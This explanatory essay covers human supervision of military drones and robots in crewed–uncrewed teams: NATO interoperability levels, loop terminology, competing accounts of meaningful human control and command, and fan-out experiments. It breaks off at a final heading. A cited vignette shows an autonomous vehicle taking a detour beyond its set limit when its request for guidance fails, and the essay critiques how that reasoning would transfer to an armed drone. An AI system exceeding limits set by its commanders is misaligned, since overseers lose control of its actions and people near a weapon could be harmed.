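# Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems in Manned–Unmanned Teams: How Much Is Needed in Combat

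## What is manned–unmanned teaming, and what does the human supervisor do?

Manned–unmanned teaming is the use of crewed and uncrewed systems together on one mission and in the same battlespace. Many armed forces now call it crewed–uncrewed teaming. For example, a helicopter crew may watch the road ahead through a drone's camera, or a fighter pilot may send an uncrewed jet forward to search for enemy aircraft. Soldiers on foot and crews at sea also work with machines in this way. Teaming lets the crew see further and gives them more weapons within reach, and the machine can go into areas where a crew might be lost.

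Definitions of manned–unmanned teaming vary in scope. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited research body, quotes two. In 2013 the US Army's aviation centre defined it as the "synchronized employment" of soldiers, crewed and uncrewed vehicles, robotics and sensors, meant to make a force better informed, deadlier and harder to kill. Donald Woldhuis and Michael Spencer described something much narrower, a common architecture and communications protocol through which a force shares the pictures its drones take. The narrower definition fits the first teams, which mostly shared video, while the Army's is broad enough to include the missile-carrying jets now in production. Neither definition covers who decides what, which is where the newer teams differ most from the old ones.

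Manned–unmanned teaming differs from two similar arrangements. In remote piloting, a crew in a ground station flies an uncrewed aircraft over a radio or satellite link, much as it would from a cockpit, and people in the aircraft's battlespace may have no say in where it goes. In the second arrangement, a weapon is sent out alone. People choose an ordinary cruise missile's target and plan its route before launch, and nobody works with it afterward. The US Air Force intends to buy nearly 28,000 cheap cruise missiles over five years, as DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). A teamed machine, by contrast, stays in contact with people fighting nearby, who can give it a new task. The same drone can join and leave a team during one flight, as the oldest American example shows.

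### Levels of interoperability

That example depended on a technical standard. A control station built for one drone could not normally operate another, so NATO wrote a standardisation agreement, STANAG 4586, on the interfaces between drones, control stations and command networks. It defines five levels of interoperability, which European Security & Defence (2019) describes in plain terms. The last column shows the levels that two versions of the Apache, the US Army's attack helicopter, had reached in 2014.

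| Level | What the crewed platform can do | Apache version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data by way of its ground station | |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone | AH-64D |
| 3 | Control the drone's payload, such as its camera | AH-64E |
| 4 | Control the payload and the aircraft, except for recovery | AH-64E |
| 5 | Do all of this and also handle take-off and recovery | |

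European Security & Defence added an unofficial "Level-X" for one crewed platform that controls several drones.

The Apache was paired with the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a drone that a ground crew normally operates. *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (Van Riper, 2014) describes both versions of the pairing, which the Army had by then deployed to Afghanistan. Crews of the AH-64D could watch a drone's video and pass it on to another Apache or to soldiers with a portable terminal. Crews of the AH-64E could also steer the camera and the drone, at ranges beyond 50 kilometres. In a 2013 test in California, a Gray Eagle sent video to an Apache more than 100 kilometres away. Without leaving their assembly area, the helicopter's crew used the video to direct artillery that destroyed a target. Van Riper, who managed the Army's Apache sensor programme, gives no measured comparison with crews who lacked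 the link, so the account shows what the equipment could do but not how much it helped.

In the test, the drone observed, the helicopter crew decided, and the guns fired. The Gray Eagle was in a support role, which covers any work short of the final use of force, including scouting, jamming, acting as a decoy, carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded and proposing targets.

The five levels measure how much access the crewed platform has to the drone, not how independently the drone operates. A level 4 drone might need steering through every turn, or it might fly a whole route on one command. The levels also do not specify who decides to shoot, because NATO's definition of "payload" includes weapons as well as cameras.

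Under these levels, one drone can have more than one supervisor. At levels 3 to 5, a unit other than the drone's own operates the drone or its payload, and NATO defines handover as passing control of the aircraft, the payload or both from one control station to another. At level 3, a ground crew may be flying the aircraft while a helicopter crew points its camera. The U.S. Army has since extended its own profiles, which build on the NATO standard, to handovers that involve several platforms at once. Finding out who was supervising a drone at a given moment may therefore mean asking about each function separately.

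### Supervisory control

A supervisor gives an autonomous system its tasks, checks that it is doing them properly, and can change or stop what it is doing when it is not. Engineers call this supervisory control. To make a drone circle a village, a remote pilot has to keep correcting its bank and height, while a supervisor marks the village on a map and software makes the corrections.

An autonomous system performs a given function without further human input once someone has started it. Autonomy therefore belongs to functions, not whole machines, and a reader can tell almost nothing about a supervisor's work from the label "autonomous drone". Automated take-off and landing in NATO's standard is an example. After planning, checks and clearance, one command launches the aircraft and sends it to its first waypoint, and another lands it. A drone that is autonomous in these functions may still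 need a person to point its camera and interpret every image.

Most of the legal and ethical argument concerns two critical functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. A machine that navigates by itself raises questions of safety and reliability, but one that picks out a vehicle and fires at it also raises the question of whether anyone decided that the people inside should die. The boundary between human and machine selection can be thin, because software that proposes targets formally leaves the selection to a person but narrows what that person is likely to consider.

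For such a function, a human is "in the loop" if the machine acts only after a person approves the action, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy, unsure or cut off by jamming, an on-the-loop system still fires its missile, and an in-the-loop system does not. Both terms apply to one function at a time, so a pilot can be on the loop for a drone's flying, ready to overrule a bad turn, and in the loop for its missiles.

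### One order, from the cockpit to the drone and back

Collaborative combat aircraft, often called loyal wingmen, are uncrewed jets built to fly with crewed fighters. Suppose the pilot of an F-22, an American stealth fighter, wants one to guard a stretch of sky to the north.

The pilot first chooses the drone, the area and the task, and enters them on a screen. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that designers have so far concentrated on tablet-like touchscreens. In one exercise, an F-22 sent such orders to an MQ-20 Avenger, an older uncrewed jet that stands in for the new ones. GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that makes the Avenger, lists the commands as performing manoeuvres, adjusting waypoints, flying a combat air patrol and engaging an airborne threat. These commands leave very different amounts to the machine. A new waypoint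 specifies a location, while an order to patrol specifies a place and a purpose and leaves the rest to the software. An order to engage also involves the critical functions.

A data link carries the order to the drone. On board, mission autonomy software turns the order into a route, speeds and turns, and flight-control software moves the aircraft accordingly. An F-22 pilot first directed a YFQ-44A, the prototype of one of the new jets, in this way in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot gave the drone "high-level tactical directives", which its software carried out in what the Air Force described as dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The test was an early step, with one drone and simulated tasks, but the Air Force wants to keep this division of labour between pilot and software.

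The drone then sends back its position, its condition and its sensor data. If its sensors detect an aircraft in the patrol area, software can track the contact, predict its course and put the drone in a good position for a shot. The pilot must decide whether the contact is hostile, whether the rules permit an attack, and whether a shot is worth taking at that moment. If the pilot approves, the software computes the details of the launch.

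In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force stated that these drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release one. In the test, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The target was digital, so the shot tested the mechanics of release but not the harder task of recognising a real aircraft as an enemy. An F-22 pilot first controlled a YFQ-44A months later, so a pilot's order and a live missile have so far been demonstrated separately.

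In the same release, General Dale White, who manages the Air Force's major weapons programmes, said the drone can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible, but how much the pilot decides depends on how wide the parameters are, which the release does not say. If they are "that aircraft, now", the pilot has selected the target and the machine only calculates the shot. If they are "any hostile aircraft in this box for the next ten minutes", a person has still authorised the release of weapons, but software will match a particular aircraft to the description. An assurance that a human makes the decision can cover both cases, even though the pilot decides much less in the second.

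Some supervision also happens before takeoff. Under the NATO standard, the operator chooses during planning what a drone will do if it loses its data link, for instance by programming a route home. The options differ in how they prioritize the emergency relative to completing the mission. The operator makes this decision hours in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which it will apply.

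### What exists in late 2026

None of the new American jets is in operational service yet, but in June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service gave a target of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Three months later, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a conference that the service intends to have at least 500 by 2032, doing "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today", according to DefenseScoop. If both targets hold, the fleet will roughly triple in about two years.

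F-22 pilots will be the first to control the drones from the air, and Trevithick reports that pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47 will follow. It is not yet settled how many drones each pilot will control. Supervisors could also work from the ground. In August 2026, the U.S. Air Force took five vendors' prototypes of a portable ground control system to a base in Ohio for trials. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to transfer control of drones to one another in flight, so a drone's supervisor could change during a mission, even to someone in another service.

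The Air Force buys the mission autonomy software separately from the aircraft. Six companies may compete to supply it, and the service plans to choose a main provider for the first batch by summer 2027. A common government-owned architecture should let any of their programs run on different airframes. This is sensible purchasing, but it could make supervision harder. A pilot who has learned how an FQ-44 reacts under one version of the software may find that the next version behaves differently in an aircraft that looks identical.

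At sea the emphasis is still on shared information. NATO set up Task Force X Baltic in June 2025 to test uncrewed vessels against underwater threats. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025) reports that the force fed data from uncrewed surface vessels through a NATO-wide command framework into an analysis tool at the alliance's maritime headquarters. This resembles the lower levels of the Apache scheme, with staff officers in place of a helicopter crew. On land, both armies in the war in Ukraine have used small wheeled and tracked robots to bring ammunition forward and carry wounded soldiers back. Operators drive many of these robots by radio from cover, so the robots share a mission with the infantry but are still remotely controlled.

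In Europe, Airbus has developed a system close to the original Apache idea. HTeaming consists of a tablet and software that let a helicopter crew control a drone in flight, and Airbus planned to make it available in late 2026, according to the helicopter magazine Vertical. The company showed in 2018 that an H145 helicopter could take control of a drone, and it took part in a full-scale European Union demonstration in 2024. China has planned for the back-seat crew member in a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter to manage the drones while the pilot flies.

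Supervisors in these programmes do quite different work, from reading a video feed to setting the limits within which a missile may launch. In nearly all of the programmes, software is taking over tasks that used to fill a crew's time. It took over flying first and is now taking over searching and aiming. This raises the question of what the supervisor must still do once the machine can do all three by itself.

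## When does human supervision count as meaningful?

Suppose a drone flying ahead of a fighter classifies a contact as hostile and requests permission to fire. The fighter's pilot sees one red icon, has two seconds to respond, and presses "approve". The pilot is in the loop, because the drone would not have fired without the approval. But the pilot would also have approved if the icon had stood for an airliner, because the pilot does not know what the drone's sensors picked up, how often its software confuses one type of aircraft with another, or what else is flying nearby.

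Being in the loop is a weak test of supervision. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, writes in *The End of the Loop* that the term sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so even someone asleep at the controls would count as in the loop. He adds that whether a person is in the loop depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

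Meaningful human control is the usual name for human involvement good enough for people to make, and take responsibility for, decisions to use force. States have not agreed on what it requires. Those who have tried to define it disagree about whether the pilot has it, largely because some look at the person pressing the button and others look at everything people did before the icon appeared.

### The person at the button

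The two-second pilot resembles an earlier example in Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), in which a person presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and has no other information. Article 36, the British not-for-profit organisation that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", said that this person did not have it. A later paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes (Article 36, 2016), starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not control in any substantial sense. The paper concludes that some human control is necessary and that it must be more than nominal.

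Moyes lists four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it. Those people need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place where it will operate. They must exercise timely judgement, and timely intervention must be possible. Finally, a framework of accountability should cover the commander and those who build the system, maintain it and supply its information.

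The pilot fails the test on information, and so has little on which to base a judgement. But Moyes applies the test to the whole attack, which may include several strikes on several objects, rather than to the button press. Suppose a commander had studied the airspace an hour earlier, ruled out civilian traffic, and authorised the drone to engage one type of aircraft there. Human judgement would then have covered the attack, and the pilot's approval would have added almost nothing. A judgement made in advance works only while the attack stays small. In equally complex surroundings, Moyes argues, a larger area or a longer duration always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own purpose may change. The danger is that armed forces will stretch the idea of "an attack" until one judgement covers a whole operation.

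Two seconds may be enough for a different pilot. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe one who has only seconds to decide on a missile shot beyond visual range, and who relies entirely on sensors and computers. They say that this pilot does have meaningful control. They require three things:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
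- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that control over it is effective.

Pilots can make an informed decision in two seconds if they have followed a contact for ten minutes, know the rules of engagement and have learned in training when the radar is misleading, but not if they have only just seen the icon.

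Horowitz and Scharre reached their components by studying how armed forces already use weapons. In an article for Just Security, they argued that a definition which excludes weapons in uncontroversial use for decades must have missed what is new about autonomy. This is a sensible check against definitions that nobody could meet, but a standard drawn from existing practice will rarely show that an existing practice is bad. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scholars, took the opposite approach in 2014. It proposed conditions that, read strictly, would disqualify both pilots: full awareness of the target area, active thought about the particular target, time to deliberate on it, and a means to abort quickly.

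At the permissive end, Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, propose that cockpit software should develop the options while a crew member keeps the right to choose another or veto them. Both are retired French Air Force officers who advise Airbus on its future combat aircraft. They see "no evident ethical issues" with this arrangement as long as the AI is trusted and reliable, which they would ensure through vetted testing, simulation and crew training. Their argument depends almost entirely on the software. A veto protects people only if the pilot can tell a bad option from a good one, which a pilot with only one icon cannot do.

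### Tracking and tracing

The philosophy paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) defines meaningful control by two conditions, rather than by whether a human presses the button. It adapts John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea, from the debate on free will, that responsibility depends on behaviour that responds to reasons. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

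Tracking depends on whether a decision would have changed if the circumstances had been different. If the drone would not have requested permission to fire on an airliner, or in an area where the commander had called off attacks, the system tracks those reasons to that extent. The pilot's approval does not track any reasons, because the pilot would have given it either way.

A trace is worth little unless it ends at someone who could have understood what the machine would do. Tracing looks easier because the drone's log presumably records who pressed "approve", but the officer who set the drone's task or the engineers who tested its classifier are more likely than the pilot to have had that understanding. The account therefore allows a system to be under meaningful control even when nobody is supervising it at the moment of firing. It also allows meaningful control to be absent while an alert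 pilot is watching, if the machine does not respond to the reasons that matter.

These conditions are hard to apply. Designers and commanders may have different reasons, and engineers need a way to measure whether a drone responds to either. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, start from more specific duties, deriving what control requires from the rules protecting civilians, the need to assign responsibility, and respect for human dignity. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, also wants states to adopt the standard, but calls it "useless" and potentially harmful until someone says what it means in practice.

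### Designing a team around moral decisions

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes that human control is meaningful when only people make moral decisions. It defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, which include privacy and safety as well as life. The rule therefore also covers unarmed machines, such as a robot that searches a house or software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile.

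Human supervision is meaningful only if the person assigned a decision has enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare failing to provide these to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. A pilot who has two seconds to judge a contact is in a similar position. The design assigns the pilot a moral decision but leaves too little time to make it, so the supervision is not meaningful even if the contact turns out to be an enemy.

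The other half of the rule is harder to apply. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship a crew chose to target. The rule is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that no clear boundary exists and leave the matter to expert judgement. They also rule out autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, yet they approve of software that recommends courses of action and estimates collateral damage, even though such software influences outcomes. The rule makes more sense if it requires that people be able to assess the machine's influence and reject it, which is why the researchers want the software to explain its advice.

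They use this definition to build a design method with three kinds of work, which designers repeat as the system develops. In the analysis, designers establish what the machine senses, how predictable it is, who decides what and under how much time pressure, and where values conflict. They do this with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians, using scenarios in which events go as expected and others in which things go wrong.

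One design option is to restrict autonomy to certain settings. The Goalkeeper naval gun, for example, fires by itself only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and debris does less harm. Another option is to choose a "team design pattern", a reusable way of dividing tasks between people and machines. For example, a surveillance drone sees more at low altitude but intrudes on the privacy of the people below. In one pattern, a person monitors the drone and takes over when civilians appear. In another, the person rules out low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone follows that rule. Designers can also combine the two by adding a human check at the last moment. Alternatively, the software can be trained to detect morally sensitive situations and pass them to a person. People have more time to think if they decide early but better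 information if they decide late, so the designers generally favour doing as much as possible beforehand and leaving room for adjustment.

Evaluation then covers whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical. In the pilot's case, the method would probably move most of the decision to before the flight, when people could settle which aircraft the drone may attack, where, and how far from civilian routes. The screen would show the evidence behind the icon. Two seconds might then be enough, because the approval would be a last check on a decision people had largely made.

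The Dutch team tried the early stages of its method with eight soldiers, who carried out a virtual-reality mission after an explosion in a block of flats. In the scenario, each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots, which searched for victims and gathered intelligence, sometimes out of sight or out of contact. Several soldiers said that human control mattered but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. They felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and they found it hard to tell whether a robot in view was their own. In a workshop a week later, the soldiers said they wanted robots to assist while people remained responsible, and they considered human judgement critical for deciding which victims to treat first.

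The designers drew new requirements from these findings, including a lower communication load and a better display of each robot's position and activity. The findings do not show that the design patterns work, because the team had not yet chosen any for the trial. The soldiers also reported feeling in control, but this does not show that they were, since the pilot who presses "approve" may feel entirely in charge without having real control.

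### Command instead of control

The soldiers' complaint about approvals resembles the objection that *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) raises to the whole concept of meaningful human control. The paper defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. It argues that such control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a human who micromanages it. An enemy can jam the link that oversight depends on, and waiting for a person loses the speed that the force bought the machine for. Armed forces also assign responsibility through command, not through constant supervision of each subordinate's actions.

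Their alternative is meaningful human command, in which people set the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave execution to the machine. It is modeled on mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army that NATO and many Western forces have adopted. A commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result. Subordinates decide how to achieve that result, acting independently but within the commander's intent, which soldiers call disciplined initiative. Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different scheme, in which people write directives for the machine in advance.

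On this account, the pilot's two seconds matter much less than whether the pilot or someone else had given the drone a purpose, limits and a level of acceptable risk, and had good reason to believe that it would act on them. The drone may not need the approval at all if these conditions were met, but if they were not, the pilot is neither controlling nor commanding it.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and needing urgent surgery. Air defences make a helicopter too dangerous, so the commander turns to an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the partly covered route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report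 if its exposure rises above normal limits, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main constraints back to the commander, then leaves.

On dry ground the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which the vehicle has the authority to accept. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only usable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the notice partway through and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

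The vignette shows clearly what delegation would look like, down to the percentages, but it is an easy case because no one uses force and the vehicle's decision to exceed its limit turns out well. The story presents that decision as good initiative, of the kind a commander would expect from a human. If an armed drone with authority to attack inside a certain area applied the same reasoning when its target left the area and its link failed, it would follow the target across the boundary and fire. Stopping the evacuation vehicle could have killed its passenger, whereas the drone's commander would usually prefer to lose the target. Hepworth and colleagues say that their concept extends to all military AI, including weapons, but the vignette supports it only for tasks in which waiting is dangerous.

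They use the story to revise an assessment that Robert Bunker made in 2020 for the Association of the United States Army. Bunker had asked which principles of mission command could apply to a machine.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense that the commander can rely on how it functions |
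| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six ratings rise. Hepworth and colleagues cite recent progress in AI as one reason, but they explain the individual ratings mainly by what the vehicle does in the vignette. They invented that vehicle, so its success cannot show that a real one would succeed. The unchanged "yes" for risk acceptance is also somewhat doubtful. A machine can calculate a risk and choose an action accordingly, but in the vignette the commander accepts the risk and the wounded soldier bears it.

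### What a machine subordinate would need

Mission command works among people partly because subordinates understand the commander's intent, can question orders, and can be punished. Commanding a machine may count as meaningful supervision even if the machine does not meet all three conditions.

An autonomous system needs some functional equivalent of understanding. Commanders check for understanding even in people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two kinds of briefing for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission and handle the risks. Without such checks, people misunderstand one another too. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio instead of briefing face to face, and in the confusion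 an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines.

The vehicle in the vignette also gives a back brief, but a correct restatement proves less from a machine. A lieutenant who can explain the purpose of a mission will probably apply the same understanding to a fallen tree or a surrendering enemy. A machine may explain the purpose with one program and plan its actions with another that may ignore it. The commander would need evidence of how the machine behaves in situations the order does not cover. This is the tracking condition again, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that the evidence is missing. Researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but the machine's side of shared understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

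A machine can partly replace a person's role in questioning orders. The vehicle requests guidance when it reaches its limit, and the Dutch pattern, in which software passes moral questions to a person, has a similar function. A machine can do this without a conscience if it reliably detects when human input is needed and has a safe default when nobody answers. But it may lack the restraint that people show without orders. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous Reaper drone tracking enemy fighters through a city, with instructions to destroy them. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires and kills several civilians, perhaps lawfully. A human might have waited one more block, where there would have been no civilians, and a commander might have assumed that anyone would do so.

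Punishment is the least necessary of the three. Engineers can correct a machine or withdraw it from service, so its good behaviour does not have to depend on fear of a court martial. But mission command among humans also divides responsibility, and a lieutenant who ignores the commander's limits answers for doing so. A machine cannot take that share of responsibility, so it has to pass to the commander, the designers or the people who certified the system. This may not always be possible, a problem known as a responsibility gap.

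Hepworth and colleagues have answers to most of this. They do not expect a commander to predict every action of the machine. Designers would build in constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations that bind the commander. Certification would come before the operation, and people would train with the machine long enough to learn its limits. Trust would run in one direction only, which they think can "possibly" be sufficient in their vignette if the machine is reliable and human oversight continues. On blame, they argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of such a system, and that military units already have ways of holding people to account. These conditions are reasonable, but under them most of the assurance comes from testing, training and limits, which Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre had already counted as parts of control.

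### The case for keeping "control"

DiNapoli's defence of meaningful human control shows the overlap more clearly, although it responds to the language of the loop and to American diplomats' rejection of the word "control", not to the proposal for command. DiNapoli considers control generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the running system, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. Similarly, a father in a park stays in control by different means. He lets his own child walk ahead because years of teaching have made the child's behaviour predictable, but he keeps closer to a neighbour's child, and he takes his own child's hand at the road.

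None of this requires the supervisor to micromanage. DiNapoli rejects the idea that control always requires the ability to intervene, and compares the supervisor to a conductor who does not play every instrument. Moyes lists a potential for intervention among the elements of control, but says only that it "may be necessary" for systems that operate over a longer period. Hepworth and colleagues criticise a narrower concept of control than the one DiNapoli and Moyes defend.

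American officials say that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure this except through control. The same question applies to meaningful human command, since a commander whose machine reliably carries out their intent is controlling it in the ordinary sense of directing and restraining it. Moyes had already made this connection in 2016, describing control over a weapon as a mechanism for achieving the commander's intent. On this reading, command is one way of exercising control, suited to machines whose behaviour people have good reason to think they can predict. The advantage of keeping the older term, "control", is that someone must still show that the machine does what the commander meant.

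The flexibility of DiNapoli's test is also its main weakness. If careful design can make up for absent supervision, a fully automatic gun may count as under human control because engineers wrote its rules. DiNapoli accepts this for the C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no human control when a weapon selects and attacks its targets. A drone swarm is a harder case, because DiNapoli allows a supervisor to control it by watching its results and correcting it after some drones have acted against the mission's intent. Those corrections affect only the swarm's later behaviour and cannot protect people the drones have already hit.

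DiNapoli's test applies separately to the drone and the pilot. The drone could be under meaningful human control if its testers understood it and its commander set suitable limits. The pilot would still be what DiNapoli calls a rubber stamp, and a log that named the pilot as the person who decided would be wrong.

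## How many machines can one person supervise in a fight?

The pilot who had two seconds to approve a shot was supervising only one drone. Air forces want each pilot to have several, and every extra drone takes attention from the rest. Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise without the team's performance falling. Published figures range from two to about a hundred, largely because the experiments involved very different amounts of supervision.

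### Deriving fan-out

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore that performance, including the time spent working out what is wrong.

Suppose a scout drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new area, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to choose one. Once the drone has its new area, the supervisor has 60 seconds before it needs help again. That is enough time for four other drones at 15 seconds each. With the first drone, that makes five:

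fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

Neglect time depends heavily on what performance counts as acceptable. A drone that might photograph slightly the wrong field could perhaps be left alone for an hour. If the drone carries a missile and may fire at the wrong vehicle, its neglect time could be close to zero.

The formula was meant for ground robots, and Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat its result as an ideal upper limit. It applies to identical machines that work independently and a supervisor who notices every problem immediately. The supervisor also never rests, because five drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one by Cummings and Guerlain on retargeting missiles in flight, in which performance fell significantly once people were busy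 more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below 70 per cent, the supervisor in the example could handle three drones (60 per cent of the cycle) but not four (80 per cent).

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT), during which a machine needs help and nobody is giving it any. Either the supervisor is busy with another machine, so that a queue forms, or the supervisor has not noticed the problem. They add this time to the interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, the limit drops from five to three:

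fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3

This correction is rough. When a problem goes unnoticed, the supervisor loses time that could have gone into fixing it. But a drone waits in a queue because the supervisor is working on another drone, and the original formula already counts that work. Waiting time also grows as drones are added, so a value measured with four drones will be too low for eight. Cummings and Mitchell say they want to set an upper limit, not predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

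### Four drones, then eight robots

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or in officer training, and none had operated drones in service. The drones flew planned routes, and the supervisor changed the plans when threats and targets changed. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

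Queues caused only a small part of the waiting, 35 seconds on average, compared with 264 seconds for problems the supervisor had not noticed. Supervisors forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without redirecting it. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

Adding the waits cut the predicted capacity by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software that helped the supervisor. There were four versions:

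- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds

The recommendations backfired because people who received them fixated on smoothing out the future schedule, missed present problems, and then faced long queues when several difficult changes came at once. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that advice also takes attention.

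Even with automatic firing, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36 per cent. Automatic firing put the supervisor on the loop, which saved interaction time because attacks could go ahead without approval, although the supervisor was still responsible for judging whether each attack was appropriate. A higher fan-out achieved this way comes partly from supervising each shot less.

In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) tested whether extra robots help at all. Thirty people from the Orlando area searched a simulated town with four ground robots in one scenario and eight in another. In each scenario, they had to spot ten armed insurgents and ten improvised bombs in the robots' video. Six times per scenario, an obstacle or new intelligence made a robot's route unusable. One group had to notice this and plan a new route themselves, while the other had RoboLeader, a software agent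 that proposed a new route for them to accept or change.

| Average result | No agent, 4 robots | No agent, 8 robots | RoboLeader, 4 robots | RoboLeader, 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, out of 10 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Score on questions about the situation | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Reported workload | 67 | 71 | 61 | 67 |

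With twice as many robots, people found about 12 of the 20 targets instead of 15, and scored roughly half as well on questions such as which areas the robots had searched. RoboLeader shortened the average mission from 23.8 minutes to 20.7, but did not significantly improve detection. Its users also enlarged the robots' video less often, which Chen and colleagues call complacency. It is unclear how much harm this did, since people who enlarged the video less often did not reliably find fewer targets. In a later experiment by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2011), people reported a significantly lower workload with RoboLeader's help than when they worked manually.

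RoboLeader took over route planning, but the searchers still had to look at every video feed, and eight feeds were too many. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, should therefore be specified for each function rather than for a whole machine, as autonomy should. The same person might be able to supervise eight robots while they drive but only four while they search.

Other estimates for ground robots fall in a similar range. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz (2004) concluded that one operator could control two semi-autonomous vehicles driving through desert or woodland. A review that Chen and colleagues cite put the plateau for robots searching for targets between four and a little over nine, depending on the robots' autonomy and the surroundings.

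### One commander and a hundred robots

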